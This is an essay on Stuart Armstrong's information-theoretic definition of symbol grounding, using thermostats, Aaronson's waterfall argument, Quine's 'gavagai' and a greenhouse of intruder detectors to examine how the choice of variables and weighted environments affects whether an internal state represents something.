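Someone can construct an external variable to match any internal variable. Armstrong raised this objection himself in March 2019, in a follow-up to the original post. The simplest method is to let x be X, so that the switch's position represents itself. Requiring x to lie outside the agent rules this out, but other methods remain.

Armstrong's example was a guard who looks into a greenhouse to check for intruders. X is whether the guard thinks someone is there. A mannequin, a gas that causes delusions, or an intruder disguised as a table might fool the guard. Let x be true whenever there is an intruder whom the guard can recognize, a mannequin that looks human enough, or a sufficient dose of the gas, and false when the intruder looks like a table. With enough such clauses, x agrees with X in every situation, so the guard is never wrong about x.

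The constructed variable could concern something other than intruders, such as a waterfall near the thermostat whose water never takes exactly the same arrangement twice. Someone could record the waterfall and the switch together, then list the states the waterfall was in when the switch was closed. Let x be true when the waterfall is in a state on the list. Because no state repeats, the switch matches x without error. If the switch was closed half the time, it carries a full bit about x, compared with 0.86 bits about the coldness of the room. Under the bare definition, the switch is a better symbol for this feature of the waterfall than for the temperature.

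Armstrong described this as a variant of a waterfall argument by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. But Aaronson set out the argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* to reject it. He named two earlier versions, one in an appendix by the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the other by Searle.

The argument that Aaronson described is about computation. It starts from a natural waterfall, such as Niagara Falls, with several possible starting states. The laws of physics carry each starting state to a final state. If those laws are reversible, no two starting states lead to the same final state. Take three starting states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, which lead to t₁, t₂ and t₃. Suppose someone wants the waterfall to compute a rule that turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1. If they label the starting states 1, 2 and 3 in order, and label t₁ as 2, t₂ as 3 and t₃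 as 1, the waterfall computes the rule under these labels.

The same trick works for any rule that rearranges a finite set of numbers, and with enough states such a rule could stand for a program that plays chess. Defenders of the argument conclude that a computation is never about anything in itself and has meaning only relative to an observer, who supplies the labels. Searle applied this conclusion to thermostats too. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, he wrote, "Any thermostat, pocket calculator, or waterfall produces 'intelligent behavior,'" reasoning that everything behaves as if it were intelligent under some description.

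Armstrong reversed this argument. The original is about whether the waterfall's states have a meaning, but in his variant the waterfall is what the switch supposedly represents. Both versions threaten his definition in the same way. If an observer can always find labels that make the match perfect, then we learn nothing about the thermostat from a good match, and Searle was right that representation depends on the observer.

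### Definitions that do all the work

Aaronson answered by imagining someone using a waterfall to play chess. The player would need a method for turning a chess position into a starting state of the water, and another for reading a good move off the final state. Aaronson thought it overwhelmingly likely that any such method would have to solve the chess problem itself, without using the waterfall in any essential way. He conjectured that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is one that plays equally well without it and needs about as much time and memory. If so, there is an observer-independent sense in which the waterfall has nothing to do with chess.

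Complexity theorists had already met a version of this difficulty. They often compare two problems by translating one into the other, so that a method for solving the second would also help to solve the first. The comparison is uninformative if the translation can use enough computing power to solve the first problem directly, because it then doesn't need the second. They therefore limit the computing resources the translation can use, for example by allowing it very little memory. Aaronson proposed the same rule for claims that one physical process is equivalent to another.

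The same rule applies to the thermostat. An observer needs only the translation "closed means too cold, open means warm enough" to get from the switch to the room's temperature. Nobody can work out the temperature from that translation alone, so the switch must be supplying some of the information. The two lists of waterfall states differ from this translation because whoever compiled them had to look up the switch's position at every moment, and so created the agreement between X and x themselves.

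Armstrong replied that x must be a concept that makes sense without reference to X, and he proposed penalizing complicated definitions. The first condition excludes "a mannequin that would fool the guard", which mentions the guard's judgement, and the second excludes the lists. He allowed for some edge cases. For example, if X is a person's estimate of whether a swan is nearby, it may be worth comparing X with both "there is a swan" and "there is a white swan" to find out whether the person counts black swans as swans.

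Armstrong did not say how large the penalty should be, but message length again gives a natural scale. Over 1,000 moments, sorting the waterfall's states into two lists takes about 1,000 yes-or-no entries, and the switch then provides at most 1,000 bits about x, so the definition is about as long as the information it lets the switch provide. The definition "the room is too cold" is one short sentence, however many moments there are, and the technician's switch provides about 859 bits about it in 1,000 trials.

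In a later piece, *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020), Armstrong made the same point about translation. He imagined a detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. A short text in both Linear A and English would be enough to decipher it, because its writers knew about the same world as its new readers. He then imagined a random text with as much information in the technical sense. Someone might devise a key that turned it into true statements about the world, but the key would have to be enormous, because it would contain essentially all of the information.

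Long definitions also tend to fail as soon as there is a new case. Aaronson explains a theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant that makes this precise. A learner sees some randomly chosen examples and looks for a rule that fits them all, in a stock of |H| candidate rules that includes the right one. The learner wants a rule that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of future cases, and accepts a probability δ of ending up with a worse one. The number of examples that suffices is

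m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

provided that future cases come from the same source as the examples. The proof is short. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)^m. With enough examples, it is unlikely that even one bad rule in the stock has survived by luck.

Suppose a perfectly reliable switch closes below some exact temperature, and there are 1,000 candidates for that temperature. To be 99% confident of finding a rule that is right 98% of the time, an observer needs 50 × ln(100,000), or about 576, readings. Now suppose the candidates are all the ways of sorting a waterfall's states into two lists. If the waterfall has only a million states, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 sortings, and the observer needs about 35 million readings, far more than there are states. There is no shortcut, because knowing which list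 one state belongs on doesn't help the observer place the next. The lists match the switch's past behavior perfectly but don't help predict its future behavior. If "predict" means more than agreeing with an existing record, the definition excludes these lists even without a penalty.

One weakness of a length penalty is that length depends on vocabulary. A language could have a single word for "in a state on the first list", which would give the contrived variable the shortest possible definition. Armstrong's *Syntax vs semantics* relies on a "sensible computer language" to measure complexity, but does not define "sensible". Aaronson faced the same difficulty, because he had assumed that a waterfall's states are written down in a reasonable way, and not in a code that already contains the solution to the chess problem. He replied that every computational problem involves a commitment of this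 kind. For example, factoring a number into primes is hard, but it is trivial if the number is given as a list of its prime factors. This reply is fair, since nobody would count that as solving the original problem, but it means that some judgement about what is reasonable comes before the mathematics.

### An X for every x

The same problem arises when an agent's senses contain more information about x than the agent uses. Armstrong imagined a superintelligence that could calculate the best possible estimate of x from everything the agent senses. Since that estimate depends only on what is inside the agent, one could call it an internal variable of the agent, but it would predict x much better than anything the agent itself uses. For example, a person's sensory data probably contain enough clues for a very good estimate of the temperature, such as whether other people's breath is visible,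 but the person may only feel that it is "kinda hot".

A thermostat's metal strip takes time to warm up, and a small wire heats it while the furnace runs. An engineer who recorded the bend of the strip over the last hour could correct for both effects and get a better estimate of the room's temperature than the switch provides. It would be odd to credit the thermostat with the engineer's estimate, because nothing in the thermostat calculates it or responds to it.

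Armstrong concluded that one should choose X by some standard other than its correlation with x. In a computer program, one could start with the variables that the programmer named. In a person, one could look for what corresponds to a name or label, for instance by asking "Are you feeling hot?" and finding out which parts of the brain the question activates and which are associated with answering "yes". The feeling differs from the answer, so he wanted investigators to use everything they know about how people use the concept, including that people who feel hot often say so.

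These standards work well for some cases. A person who practices estimating temperatures will develop an inner estimate that is more accurate than the ordinary feeling of heat. Armstrong was willing to count this estimate as one of the person's variables, because the person has conscious access to it and can write it down. The standards are harder to apply to an untrained person, who may allow for having a fever when estimating the temperature and so do a little better than the feeling alone. It is unclear whether that estimate was already in the brain or the person made it up to answer the question.

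Armstrong's hardest case was someone who has an accurate gut instinct about whether other people are trustworthy but hardly ever relies on it. This person represents trustworthiness well if X is the instinct, but badly if X is the conscious opinion, which the instinct influences only a little. Mutual information can be calculated for both, but it can't be used to determine which of them is what the person thinks.

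Armstrong's later work relaxes this standard. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, he described an agent who feels fear and disgust together only when cold. An observer could treat the combination as a single variable, name it "cold" and use it to predict the temperature, even though the agent has no such concept. Armstrong allowed the observer to regard "cold" as one of the agent's well-grounded symbols. He added that an observer could be completely wrong about what goes on inside an agent and still find its symbols perfectly grounded. This is reasonable for using other people as sources of information, but less satisfactory for finding out what they represent, which was the purpose of his 2019 standards.

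### Who proposes the pairing

Armstrong's last piece of advice in 2019 was never to search for variables by maximizing the correlation. He wrote that his method fails if one keeps adjusting X to fit x better, or x to fit X. For example, suppose an observer records the position of a switch on ten occasions, then compares the record with 1,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. Each sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the record exactly, so the chance that at least one matches is about 62%. The match would be remarkable if the observer had picked that sequence beforehand, but a match found by searching all 1,000 is no evidence that the coin tosses are related to the switch.

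The definition is therefore a test for a pairing that someone has already proposed on other grounds. For example, a variable that a programmer named "temperature" may store the humidity by mistake. The name is a reason to test the variable against temperature, and the test will expose the error.

A pairing that looks obvious can also fail the test. The thermostat described earlier closes its switch at 19.5 °C, which turns the heater on, and opens it at 20.5 °C. If the room warms at a steady rate while the switch is closed and cools at a steady rate while it is open, the room is below 20 °C for half of each phase. While the thermostat is running normally, its switch therefore carries no information about whether the room is above or below 20 °C, but it does indicate without error whether the room is warming or cooling.

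But the definition does not specify which pairings to test. Armstrong acknowledged in the original post that he had assumed the variables were given, and two readers of *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* objected. One complained that, given where the project was heading, he was not entitled to assume an ontology, meaning a division of the world into things and features. This seems right, because Armstrong eventually wanted to look for models inside human brains, where the variables are not given in advance.

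The other reader argued that starting from variables already assumes that the gap between symbol and meaning has been bridged, since a child understands cups by using them long before learning a word for them. This is too strong as a criticism of the definition, because X can be something quite unlike a word, such as the bend of a metal strip. The objection is stronger against the claim to have solved the symbol grounding problem, because dividing what goes on in a child's head into variables is a large part of that problem.

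Researchers who study causes have the same gap in their methods. They usually work with high-level variables, such as the temperature of a room, rather than the positions of molecules, and their techniques take those variables as given. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, which summarizes work by Rubenstein from 2017, offers a criterion for choosing them. A variable is a good choice if a given value always has the same effect, whatever underlying details produce that value. The temperature of the air touching a thermostat's strip fits this criterion well, since many arrangements of molecules give the same temperature and bend the strip equally. The contrived feature of the waterfall fits it poorly, because putting the water into a state on one list or the other has no effect on the switch. The average temperature of the room falls in between, because if the room is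 warm near the ceiling and cold near the floor, the effect on the strip depends on the thermostat's height.

This criterion depends less on an observer than a preference for short definitions does, but it adds causation to a definition that had mentioned only prediction. It also favours the strip over the room, although people care about the room. "The strip is cold" is as short as "the room is cold", makes sense without reference to the switch, and matches the switch more closely. Nothing in Armstrong's replies favours the room. Once someone has fixed X, x and the probabilities, the 0.86 bits are as objective as the temperature, and Searle could not say that they exist only in the eye of the beholder. But people test the switch against the room because they live there and want it to be warm.

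## How the choice of environments changes the answer

The technician's thermostat provided 0.86 bits of information about whether the room was too cold, but only in a test room where no sunlight fell on the sensor and nobody had disturbed the wiring. Someone who doubts that thermostats represent temperature could reply by finding a house where the same thermostat works badly.

Disputes of this kind led Armstrong to include a set of environments in his definition. He observed in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* that opponents who deny that a system has "genuine" understanding treat error as the sign that understanding is missing, and that people can check for errors. He therefore wanted to keep track of which environments cause them.

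However, the same error can support opposite conclusions. When an electric blanket's control sits on a radiator, McCarthy could say that it has a false thought about the room, while a sceptic would say that it has no thoughts about the room. At least for representation, which description is right depends on the choice of E. If E includes all the bedrooms in which people use such blankets, the control's state predicts the room's temperature fairly well, so the control represents the room but occasionally misrepresents it, as it does on the radiator. If E includes only bedrooms where the control sits on a hot radiator, its state predicts almost nothing about the room, so it doesn't represent the room.

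Artiga and Sebastián explain in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that Dretske's 1981 theory required the outside state to be certain, given the inner state and the background conditions. An inner state could therefore never represent something false. Armstrong's definition permits some errors, because X only has to predict x "well".

### Four ways of keeping track of temperature

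The agents in Armstrong's main example are a thermostat, a person, and an idealized superintelligent robot that badly wants to record the correct temperature. The person has two internal variables, the feeling that it is hot here and the estimate they make when strongly motivated to get the temperature right, with thermometers and similar tools available. The external variable is the average temperature around the agent.

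| Internal variable | In a laboratory | In typical surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat's temperature reading | Follows the temperature | Goes wrong in some situations |
| Person's feeling of heat | Poor guide | Poor guide |
| Motivated person's estimate | Follows the temperature | Follows the temperature |
| Robot's record | Follows the temperature | Follows it, probably more precisely than the person |

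The feeling of heat is a poor guide to temperature in almost every environment. It is too coarse to distinguish similar temperatures, and a fever, a chill, anger or a recent walk in the cold can distort it. In the laboratory, the thermostat therefore represents the temperature better than the feeling does. Few people would conclude that the thermostat is more likely to have beliefs about temperature than someone who feels hot, which is another reason to treat the definition as an account of representation only.

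How badly the feeling predicts x also depends on the choice of x. Armstrong pointed out that temperature originally derives from the feeling of heat. Scientists extended this everyday notion into a rigorously defined one, which turned out not to match the feeling very well. In winter, for instance, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, because metal draws heat from the hand faster. The feeling is a better guide to how fast the body is losing heat than to the temperature of its surroundings.

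In typical surroundings, the thermostat's thermometer may end up in the sun and read too high. A person or a robot in charge of the thermometer could move it into the shade. The thermostat cannot, and Armstrong described it as having no understanding of the problem.

However, the definition requires only that the reading keep predicting the temperature, which a designer can achieve by means other than that understanding. For example, weather stations keep their thermometers in white slatted boxes to keep sunlight off them. On a sunny day, a thermometer in such a box predicts the temperature as well as one whose owner keeps moving it into the shade. Good prediction across many environments is therefore evidence of understanding only if nobody has deliberately made the prediction easy.

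### Temperature or current

In the laboratory, the thermostat's reading matches both the temperature and the current in the wire from the thermometer almost perfectly, so it could be a symbol for either. In typical surroundings, the current does not always match the room's temperature. If the thermometer is in the sun, the reading still matches the current but is too high for the room. If someone replaces the wire, the reading matches the current in the new wire but may be unrelated to the temperature. Armstrong concluded that the thermostat is not "really" measuring temperature and that "measuring current is a much better description".

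The current's advantage doesn't depend on sunlight or swapped wires. The temperature affects the reading only through the current, so by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, the reading cannot carry more information about the temperature than about the current. This is true whatever environments one chooses and however common each is. At most, the reading carries equal information about the two, as it nearly does in the laboratory.

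The same reasoning applies to people. Everything a person senses about a room arrives through the nerves, so the person's estimate carries at least as much information about nerve signals as about the room. Artiga and Sebastián raise this problem against the theories of Chris Eliasmith and Marius Usher, on which an inner state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical dependence with. They consider a network of brain cells that responds to faces. Its activity normally depends more closely on activity in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing, than on faces. On those theories, the network would represent the thalamus and not faces, which Artiga and Sebastián find extremely counterintuitive.

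Armstrong can avoid this result for people because his definition does not select a single best match. One internal variable can be a symbol for several external ones if it predicts each of them well. In typical surroundings, a motivated person's estimate predicts the temperature well, even if it predicts some pattern of nerve signals better. The thermostat's reading predicts the current well in those surroundings, but the temperature less well. The estimate and the reading therefore differ in how well they predict the temperature, whether or not the current is the reading's best match.

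Armstrong's penalty for complicated definitions also favours the temperature over nerve signals as what a person's estimate represents. A person can arrive at an estimate of 15 °C by looking at a column of mercury, reading a digital display or asking a neighbour. The nerve signals in these cases have little in common except their connection with the temperature, so a definition that covered all of them would be very long. The penalty doesn't favour the temperature over the current in the thermostat's case, because "the current in the wire" is as short as "the temperature of the room". Other philosophers choose between temperature and current by asking what causes the reading or what the reading is for.

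### Variables that never come apart

Armstrong imagines training a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to sort pictures of black cats from pictures of white dogs. The trainer may believe the network has learned to recognize animals when it has learned only to recognize colours. Its output is a symbol for both "cat" and "black", since it predicts both perfectly in the training pictures.

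Armstrong argued that it makes no real sense to ask, within the training environment, whether the output stands for "cat" or "black". There are no white cats or black dogs there, so he called the two words synonyms in that environment. Separating them requires showing the network a new kind of picture. Here is what would happen if the network responded only to colour and each kind of picture were equally common.

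| Pictures | Information about colour, in bits | Information about species, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Black cats and white dogs | 1 | 1 |
| White cats and black dogs | 1 | 1 |
| All four kinds | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the network labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat". An observer who knows this can reverse the labels, so the output still carries a full bit of information about species. Only the mixed set shows that the network sorts by colour.

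The words "all along" seem to make Armstrong's claim too strong. Two networks could give identical answers on every training picture, although one would call a white cat "cat" and the other would call it "dog". They already differ during training, before anyone shows them a white cat, because what each would do depends on how training has left it. The training pictures cannot reveal this difference. "Interchangeable for prediction within E" would describe the two labels more accurately than "synonyms".

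Armstrong applied the same reasoning to an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" on seeing a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "food", "let's go hunting", "there will be a storm tonight" or "undetached rabbit part" (a part still attached to its rabbit). Quine argued that the evidence would never settle the translation.

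Armstrong took X to be whatever becomes active in the speaker's brain when the speaker says "gavagai". Enough observations would show whether X better predicts rabbits or storms, so that part of the dispute is empirical. But an undetached rabbit part is present whenever a rabbit is. Armstrong counted X as a symbol for both if no situation that speakers of the language would ordinarily meet could separate the two. He added that an extraordinary situation might separate them, but we could not then be sure whether the speaker had meant one of them from the start or was extending the word to a new case.

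Widening E to include white cats separates "cat" from "black", but no widening can separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", because no environment, however strange, contains one without the other. If two external variables agree in every situation, any internal variable has exactly the same mutual information with both.

One could change the external variable from whether a rabbit is present to how many there are, since one rabbit has many parts. Quine anticipated this and replied that the linguist would first have to translate the speaker's words for counting and sameness, and that those translations would be uncertain in the same way.

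Armstrong suggested looking inside the speaker instead. There might be one internal variable for "part of an animal" and another for "undetached", and an investigator could check whether both become active along with X. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, he added that people can use language to draw distinctions they have never encountered, so a speaker might be able to say which of the two "gavagai" means. Both suggestions are sensible, but they go beyond the definition because they concern how internal variables relate to each other, not how well one of them predicts something outside.

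The objection is stronger for belief than for representation. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may apply to the same animals, but they differ in meaning, and someone could believe that a frog has a heart without having an opinion about its kidneys. The same can happen when two descriptions must apply to the same things. A triangle with three equal sides always has three equal angles, but a child can notice that the sides are equal before learning about the angles. Mutual information is the same for both descriptions in each pair, so it can't distinguish a belief about one from a belief about the other.

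We have less reason to care about such distinctions with a thermostat. Nothing in it could correspond to believing that the room is cold without believing that the air in the room is cold, so the choice between those sentences is probably up to whoever is describing it.

### Why a set of environments is not enough

Mutual information also depends on how common each environment is. Heemskerk (2025) points out in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* that applying information theory requires identifying probability distributions over measurable outcomes. The weights someone gives to the environments can change the answer completely.

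Suppose the thermostat that is wrong 2% of the time spends half its time on a wall where the sun heats the sensor. The room is too cold half the time in both places, but on the sunny wall the switch always stays open, as if the room were warm, so it provides 0 bits. An observer who sees the switch but doesn't know where the thermostat is would, on average, get these results in 1,000 readings.

| | Switch closed | Switch open | Total |
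|---|---|---|---|
| Room too cold | 245 | 255 | 500 |
| Room warm enough | 5 | 495 | 500 |

A closed switch is as trustworthy as before, because the sun never closes it. In 245 of the 250 cases the room is too cold, and 0.141 bits of uncertainty remain. An open switch has become a poor guide. It occurs in 750 cases, the room is too cold in 255 of them, and 0.925 bits remain. The average, weighted by how often each position occurs, gives

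I(X;x) = 1 − (0.25 × 0.141 + 0.75 × 0.925) ≈ 0.27 bits

If the thermostat spends only 1% of its time in the sun, the same calculation gives 0.83 bits. The next table also shows how much an observer would learn from the switch if she knew when the sun was on the sensor, and so knew when to ignore the switch.

| Share of time in the sun | Observer cannot tell, in bits | Observer knows, in bits |
|---|---|---|
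| 0% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The three middle rows have the same device and the same two environments. McCarthy and Searle could agree on E and still disagree about whether the thermostat represents the temperature, if one thought mostly about well-placed thermostats and the other gave the sunny wall equal weight.

Adding environments can make a device look better as well as worse. Suppose an unheated shed has a thermostat that never errs. In January the shed is always too cold and the switch is always closed. In July the shed is always warm and the switch is always open. Within either month the switch provides 0 bits, because the observer already knows whether the shed is too cold. Across both months, weighted equally, it provides 1 bit. Armstrong explained Searle's denial by the opposite effect, the thermostat's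 poor performance in general environments.

A pooled figure also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A thermostat that was wrong one time in five everywhere would provide about 0.28 bits, close to the 0.27 bits from the thermostat that works well in half of its environments and not at all in the other half. A buyer with a shady wall should still prefer the second thermostat, because it works well in the shade.

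Stegmann draws a similar distinction with footprints in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*. Suppose that footprints of a certain shape raise the probability that quail live in a forest by 94%. If the forest also had many pheasants with indistinguishable footprints, the increase might be only 54%. The footprints are a strong sign of quail in the actual forest, but they would not remain one if pheasants moved in. A sign's strength in one place is separate from its reliability across places, and a single average mixes the two.

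### Knowing which environment obtains

A pooled figure can be low even when no thermostat errs. Suppose two thermostats never err, but one is wired in reverse, so that its switch is open when the room is too cold and closed when it is warm enough. An observer who knows the wiring gets 1 bit from either switch. If both kinds are equally common and the observer doesn't know which one she is looking at, either switch position leaves "too cold" and "warm enough" equally likely, so the pooled figure is 0 bits. If only one thermostat in a hundred is wired in reverse, the figure is 0.92 bits.

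In the equal case, the observer can check the room once with a thermometer, find out which thermostat she has, and get a full bit from every later reading of the switch. The check changes only her knowledge, so it would be strange to say that the switch represented the temperature after she checked but not before.

Armstrong's definition requires that knowing X "allows one to predict" x, but he did not specify what else the predictor knows. If she knows nothing about the wiring, even a perfect sensor can fail the test. If she knows every detail of the environment, the sensor is useless to her because she already knows the room's temperature. A sensible test should therefore let her know the standing conditions, such as the wiring, but not the conditions the device is meant to register. That rule works well for thermostats, although it relies on someone's view of what those conditions are.

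People make this kind of allowance for each other all the time. Armstrong's later piece on symbol grounding describes two people who estimate how many others are in a room. Each should trust the other's estimate when the other is in the room, but not after they swap places. To use someone's opinion as evidence, one needs an idea of what that person is in a position to know.

The marine bacteria with magnets are a natural case of reversed wiring. The magnets that guide them down to safer water in the northern hemisphere would guide them up, away from it, in the southern. If both hemispheres are given equal weight, the direction in which the magnets point does not predict where the safe water is. A bacterium does not need to detect which hemisphere it is in, because it stays in one. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose work Stegmann describes, used this case to argue that a correlation that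 holds only within a limited region can still be useful, as long as the organisms that rely on it stay there.

### When the outside variable gives out

Environments can also become so unusual that x no longer has a clear value. Armstrong's example is whether something is natural. In a set that contains an oak tree, a louse, an aircraft carrier and a window, everyone can sort the natural things from the others. Cows are harder to classify. A cow designed by genetic engineers is not natural, and a cow that evolved without human interference is. An identical cow produced by selective breeding is arguably natural. The answer is even less clear if the cow evolved because people had changed its surroundings, and it may depend on whether they foresaw the result.

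Armstrong thought that failing to understand a concept in a situation where it makes no sense is not really a failure to understand. Someone who hesitates over the last cow, for example, has not missed a fact. So before concluding that an agent does not represent x in some strange environment, one should check that x is well defined there. Armstrong thought that "good" is well defined for humans across a large class of environments, but that people could extend it to other kinds of agents in several ways. An agent that disagreed with us about whether a robot was good might be extending the concept differently.

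Even the average temperature around an agent has this problem to some degree. For a thermostat in a doorway between a heated hall and a frozen yard, the average depends on how far around the thermostat one measures. The average might be 5 °C at one distance and 15 °C at another, and neither figure would be wrong. An observer has to choose a distance before she can count the thermostat's errors.

The thermostat's failure on the sunny wall can't be excused by saying that the temperature was ill defined, though a defender could try that excuse for every failure. Anyone in that room with a shaded thermometer can establish that the air is at 15 °C, and people who know all the facts don't disagree about it. With the cow, people may know the whole history of the breed and still disagree about whether it is natural. Persistent disagreement among well-informed people is a reasonable sign that x is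 ill defined, rather than that the device is at fault.

### Who chooses the environments

If nothing restricts the choice of environments, someone can find a set that suits any claim. Suppose a person tosses a coin every morning for a year, and afterwards lists the days when it landed heads and the weather was cold, or it landed tails and the weather was warm. On the listed days, the coin predicts the weather perfectly. This list is the counterpart of the waterfall's contrived feature, and the remedy is again to require that E make sense without reference to whether X and x agree. Stegmann describes a condition of Nicholas Shea's that would also exclude the list. For Shea, a sign carries information within a region only if the correlation holds there for a common natural reason.

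Many sets of environments, and many ways of weighting them, would pass these tests, so someone still has to choose. For a thermostat, the obvious choice is the environments its designer had in mind. A designer who tells installers to use an inside wall, away from direct sun, has excluded sunny walls or given them very little weight. By this standard, the thermostat represents the temperature well, and a thermostat in the sun is being misused. But Searle would welcome this proposal, because he argued that we speak of a thermostat's beliefs only because we built it for our own purposes.

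Living things have no designer, but their history can determine which environments count. Millikan required a correlation strong enough within its region to have influenced how organisms use the sign, through natural selection or learning. For the bacteria, this selects the northern ocean, regardless of anyone's opinion. Stegmann points out that information then becomes a relation between the sign, what it is a sign of, and a user with the right history. Millikan later gave up the view that natural information is an objective commodity in the world, after finding it persistently difficult to determine the class of cases in which to measure a correlation.

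Artiga and Sebastián describe a problem for theories on which content depends on how common things are. Drone flies are harmless but look like honeybees, so predators avoid them. Suppose that a certain brain state occurs in a predator with a probability of 0.6 when it sees either insect, and that 40% of these insects are honeybees and 60% are drone flies. The brain state is then better evidence of a drone fly than of a bee. If a theory says that each inner state represents what it best indicates, the predator represents harmless flies, which makes it hard to explain why the predator avoids them. They object that, on such a theory, killing some bees could change what an animal represents.

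This objection has some force against Armstrong's definition, but less than against the theories it was aimed at, because he did not define x as whatever X indicates best. Suppose that half of the insects a bird meets look like bees, and that the brain state occurs exactly when the bird sees one of these. If all the bee-like insects are bees, the state carries 1 bit about whether a bee is present. If half of them are drone flies, it carries 0.31 bits, even though the bird's brain may be exactly as it was before the flies arrived.

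A third possibility is to weight environments according to the speaker's interests. A householder who wonders whether to trust her thermostat cares about her own house and climate, so she should weight environments by how often she expects them. A manufacturer who handles complaints from several countries needs different weights. This approach is the most natural for practical purposes, and it fits McCarthy's remark that an ascription is useful relative to what someone knows. The householder and the manufacturer can then give different answers about the same thermostat without either being mistaken.

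To avoid all these choices, one could include every possible environment. Eliasmith's theory, as Artiga and Sebastián quote it, measures statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions". But each environment still needs a weight. A *simplicity prior* can assign weights without reference to anyone's purposes, by halving an environment's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. This works badly for thermostats. Suppose it takes one extra bit to specify that the wiring is reversed. Reversed wiring then gets half as much weight as normal wiring, or a third of the total, however rarely installers make the mistake. An observer who didn't know the wiring would get only 0.08 bits about the temperature from a perfect thermostat. Description lengths also depend on the language used, as they did for contrived variables.

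A thermostat can represent the temperature across ordinary living rooms but fail to do so across every situation a thermostat might be in. Representation therefore depends on the range of environments, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion, just as a plant's hardiness depends on the climate and not on what the gardener thinks. In a 2020 piece, Armstrong replaces the question of whether an agent's symbols are well grounded with the question of what they are grounded as, "and in what contexts". Two people who disagree may find that they no longer do once they specify which contexts they mean.

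Searle would still want to know whether the thermostat represents the temperature, yes or no. To answer, someone has to treat one weighted set of environments as the one that matters, and it is hard to see who could do this for a thermostat except its makers and users. More elaborate theories face similar suspicions. Replying to critics of his book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea takes up Frances Egan's charge that his account of content includes a pragmatic element he had not recognized, one that depends on people's purposes.

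Some comparisons hold under every choice of weights. Someone who can see both the thermostat and the sunlight on its sensor always has at least as much information about the room as someone who sees only the thermostat. Armstrong's ranking of a motivated person above a thermostat therefore holds, provided that the person also consults the thermostat and makes good use of everything she sees. But whether the thermostat represents the temperature better overall than a person's unaided feeling of heat depends on how common houses are where someone has swapped the wire. The thermostat does better in the laboratory, but the feeling may well do better in those houses, since it still roughly follows the temperature.

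## Deception and the limits of any detector

A thermostat's sensor can end up in the sun by accident, but someone who wants the thermostat to fail can also hold a flame near the sensor when that will cause an error. Such an adversary is a special kind of environment because they look for the detector's weaknesses and create the situations in which X fails to predict x, while accidents usually happen regardless of those weaknesses.

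Suppose a greenhouse has an alarm that rings whenever someone opens the door, and only then. Its owner tests it on many nights. On half of them an intruder gets in, and 95% of the intruders use the door while the rest climb through a window. The alarm is right on 97.5% of the nights and provides about 0.85 bits of information about whether someone is inside. A burglar who has heard about the alarm will always choose the window. Against such burglars, the alarm is silent every night and provides 0 bits, although the door, the window and the alarm have not changed.

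To leave an observer with no information, an adversary has to make the alarm equally likely to ring whether or not there is a burglar inside. Causing errors is not enough. Suppose the burglar climbs through the window on some nights, and on all the others opens the door from outside and walks away. The alarm is then wrong every night, so anyone who notices the pattern can reverse the signal and gain a full bit. If the burglar instead tosses a coin each night to decide whether to open the door, the observer gains nothing.

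### Five detectors in a greenhouse

In 2019 Armstrong replaced his temperature example with one about a greenhouse, which he called more illustrative in a note added to *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. People sense temperature only crudely, but they are very good at telling whether another person is present. The external variable x is whether any human is in the greenhouse, which was empty at the start. Armstrong considered five detectors, each with its own internal variable.

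| Detector | How an intruder might get past it | What might cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on the door | Climbing through a window | Wind or an earthquake opening the door |
| Camera that responds to anything of roughly human size and temperature | Spraying the lens with paint that blocks infrared | A bear |
| Motivated guard who looks in from time to time | Disguising himself as a table | A mannequin, or a gas that causes delusions |
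| Person with plenty of time and money who does nothing else | Manipulation suited to that person's character | Similar manipulation |
| Superintelligent robot with the same task | Only some extremely complicated scheme | Only some extremely complicated scheme |

The door alarm resembles the thermostat. It predicts whether the circuit through the door is unbroken much better than it predicts whether anyone is inside, so Armstrong thought that if its signal means anything, it means something closer to the state of the circuit. The guard is much harder to fool in either direction, though Armstrong thought it was probably easier to make the guard see someone who isn't there than to hide someone who is.

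According to Armstrong, each detector works in a much larger set of environments than the ones before it. The resourceful person, for example, has the guard's advantages and can add alarms, cameras and crowds of onlookers. But a larger set does not always contain the smaller ones. Here is how the first three detectors would do against four break-ins.

| What the intruder does | Door alarm | Heat camera | Guard |
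|---|---|---|---|
| Walks in through the door | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Climbs through a window | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| Sprays the lens, then uses the door | Detects | Misses | Detects |
| Uses the door, disguised as a table | Detects | Detects | Misses |

Each detector catches three of the four break-ins, and each misses one that the other two catch. The guard is still the best of the three, because burglars rarely disguise themselves as furniture. A "larger" set of environments must therefore mean a more probable one, not one with more members. Armstrong measured size this way, starting from a prior that favours simple environments and updating it on the assumption that the world is roughly as we believe it to be. He was willing to bet that the probability of success would rise from the door alarm to the robot. That bet seems safe in our world, though the door alarm would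 be the better choice if all burglars disguised themselves as furniture.

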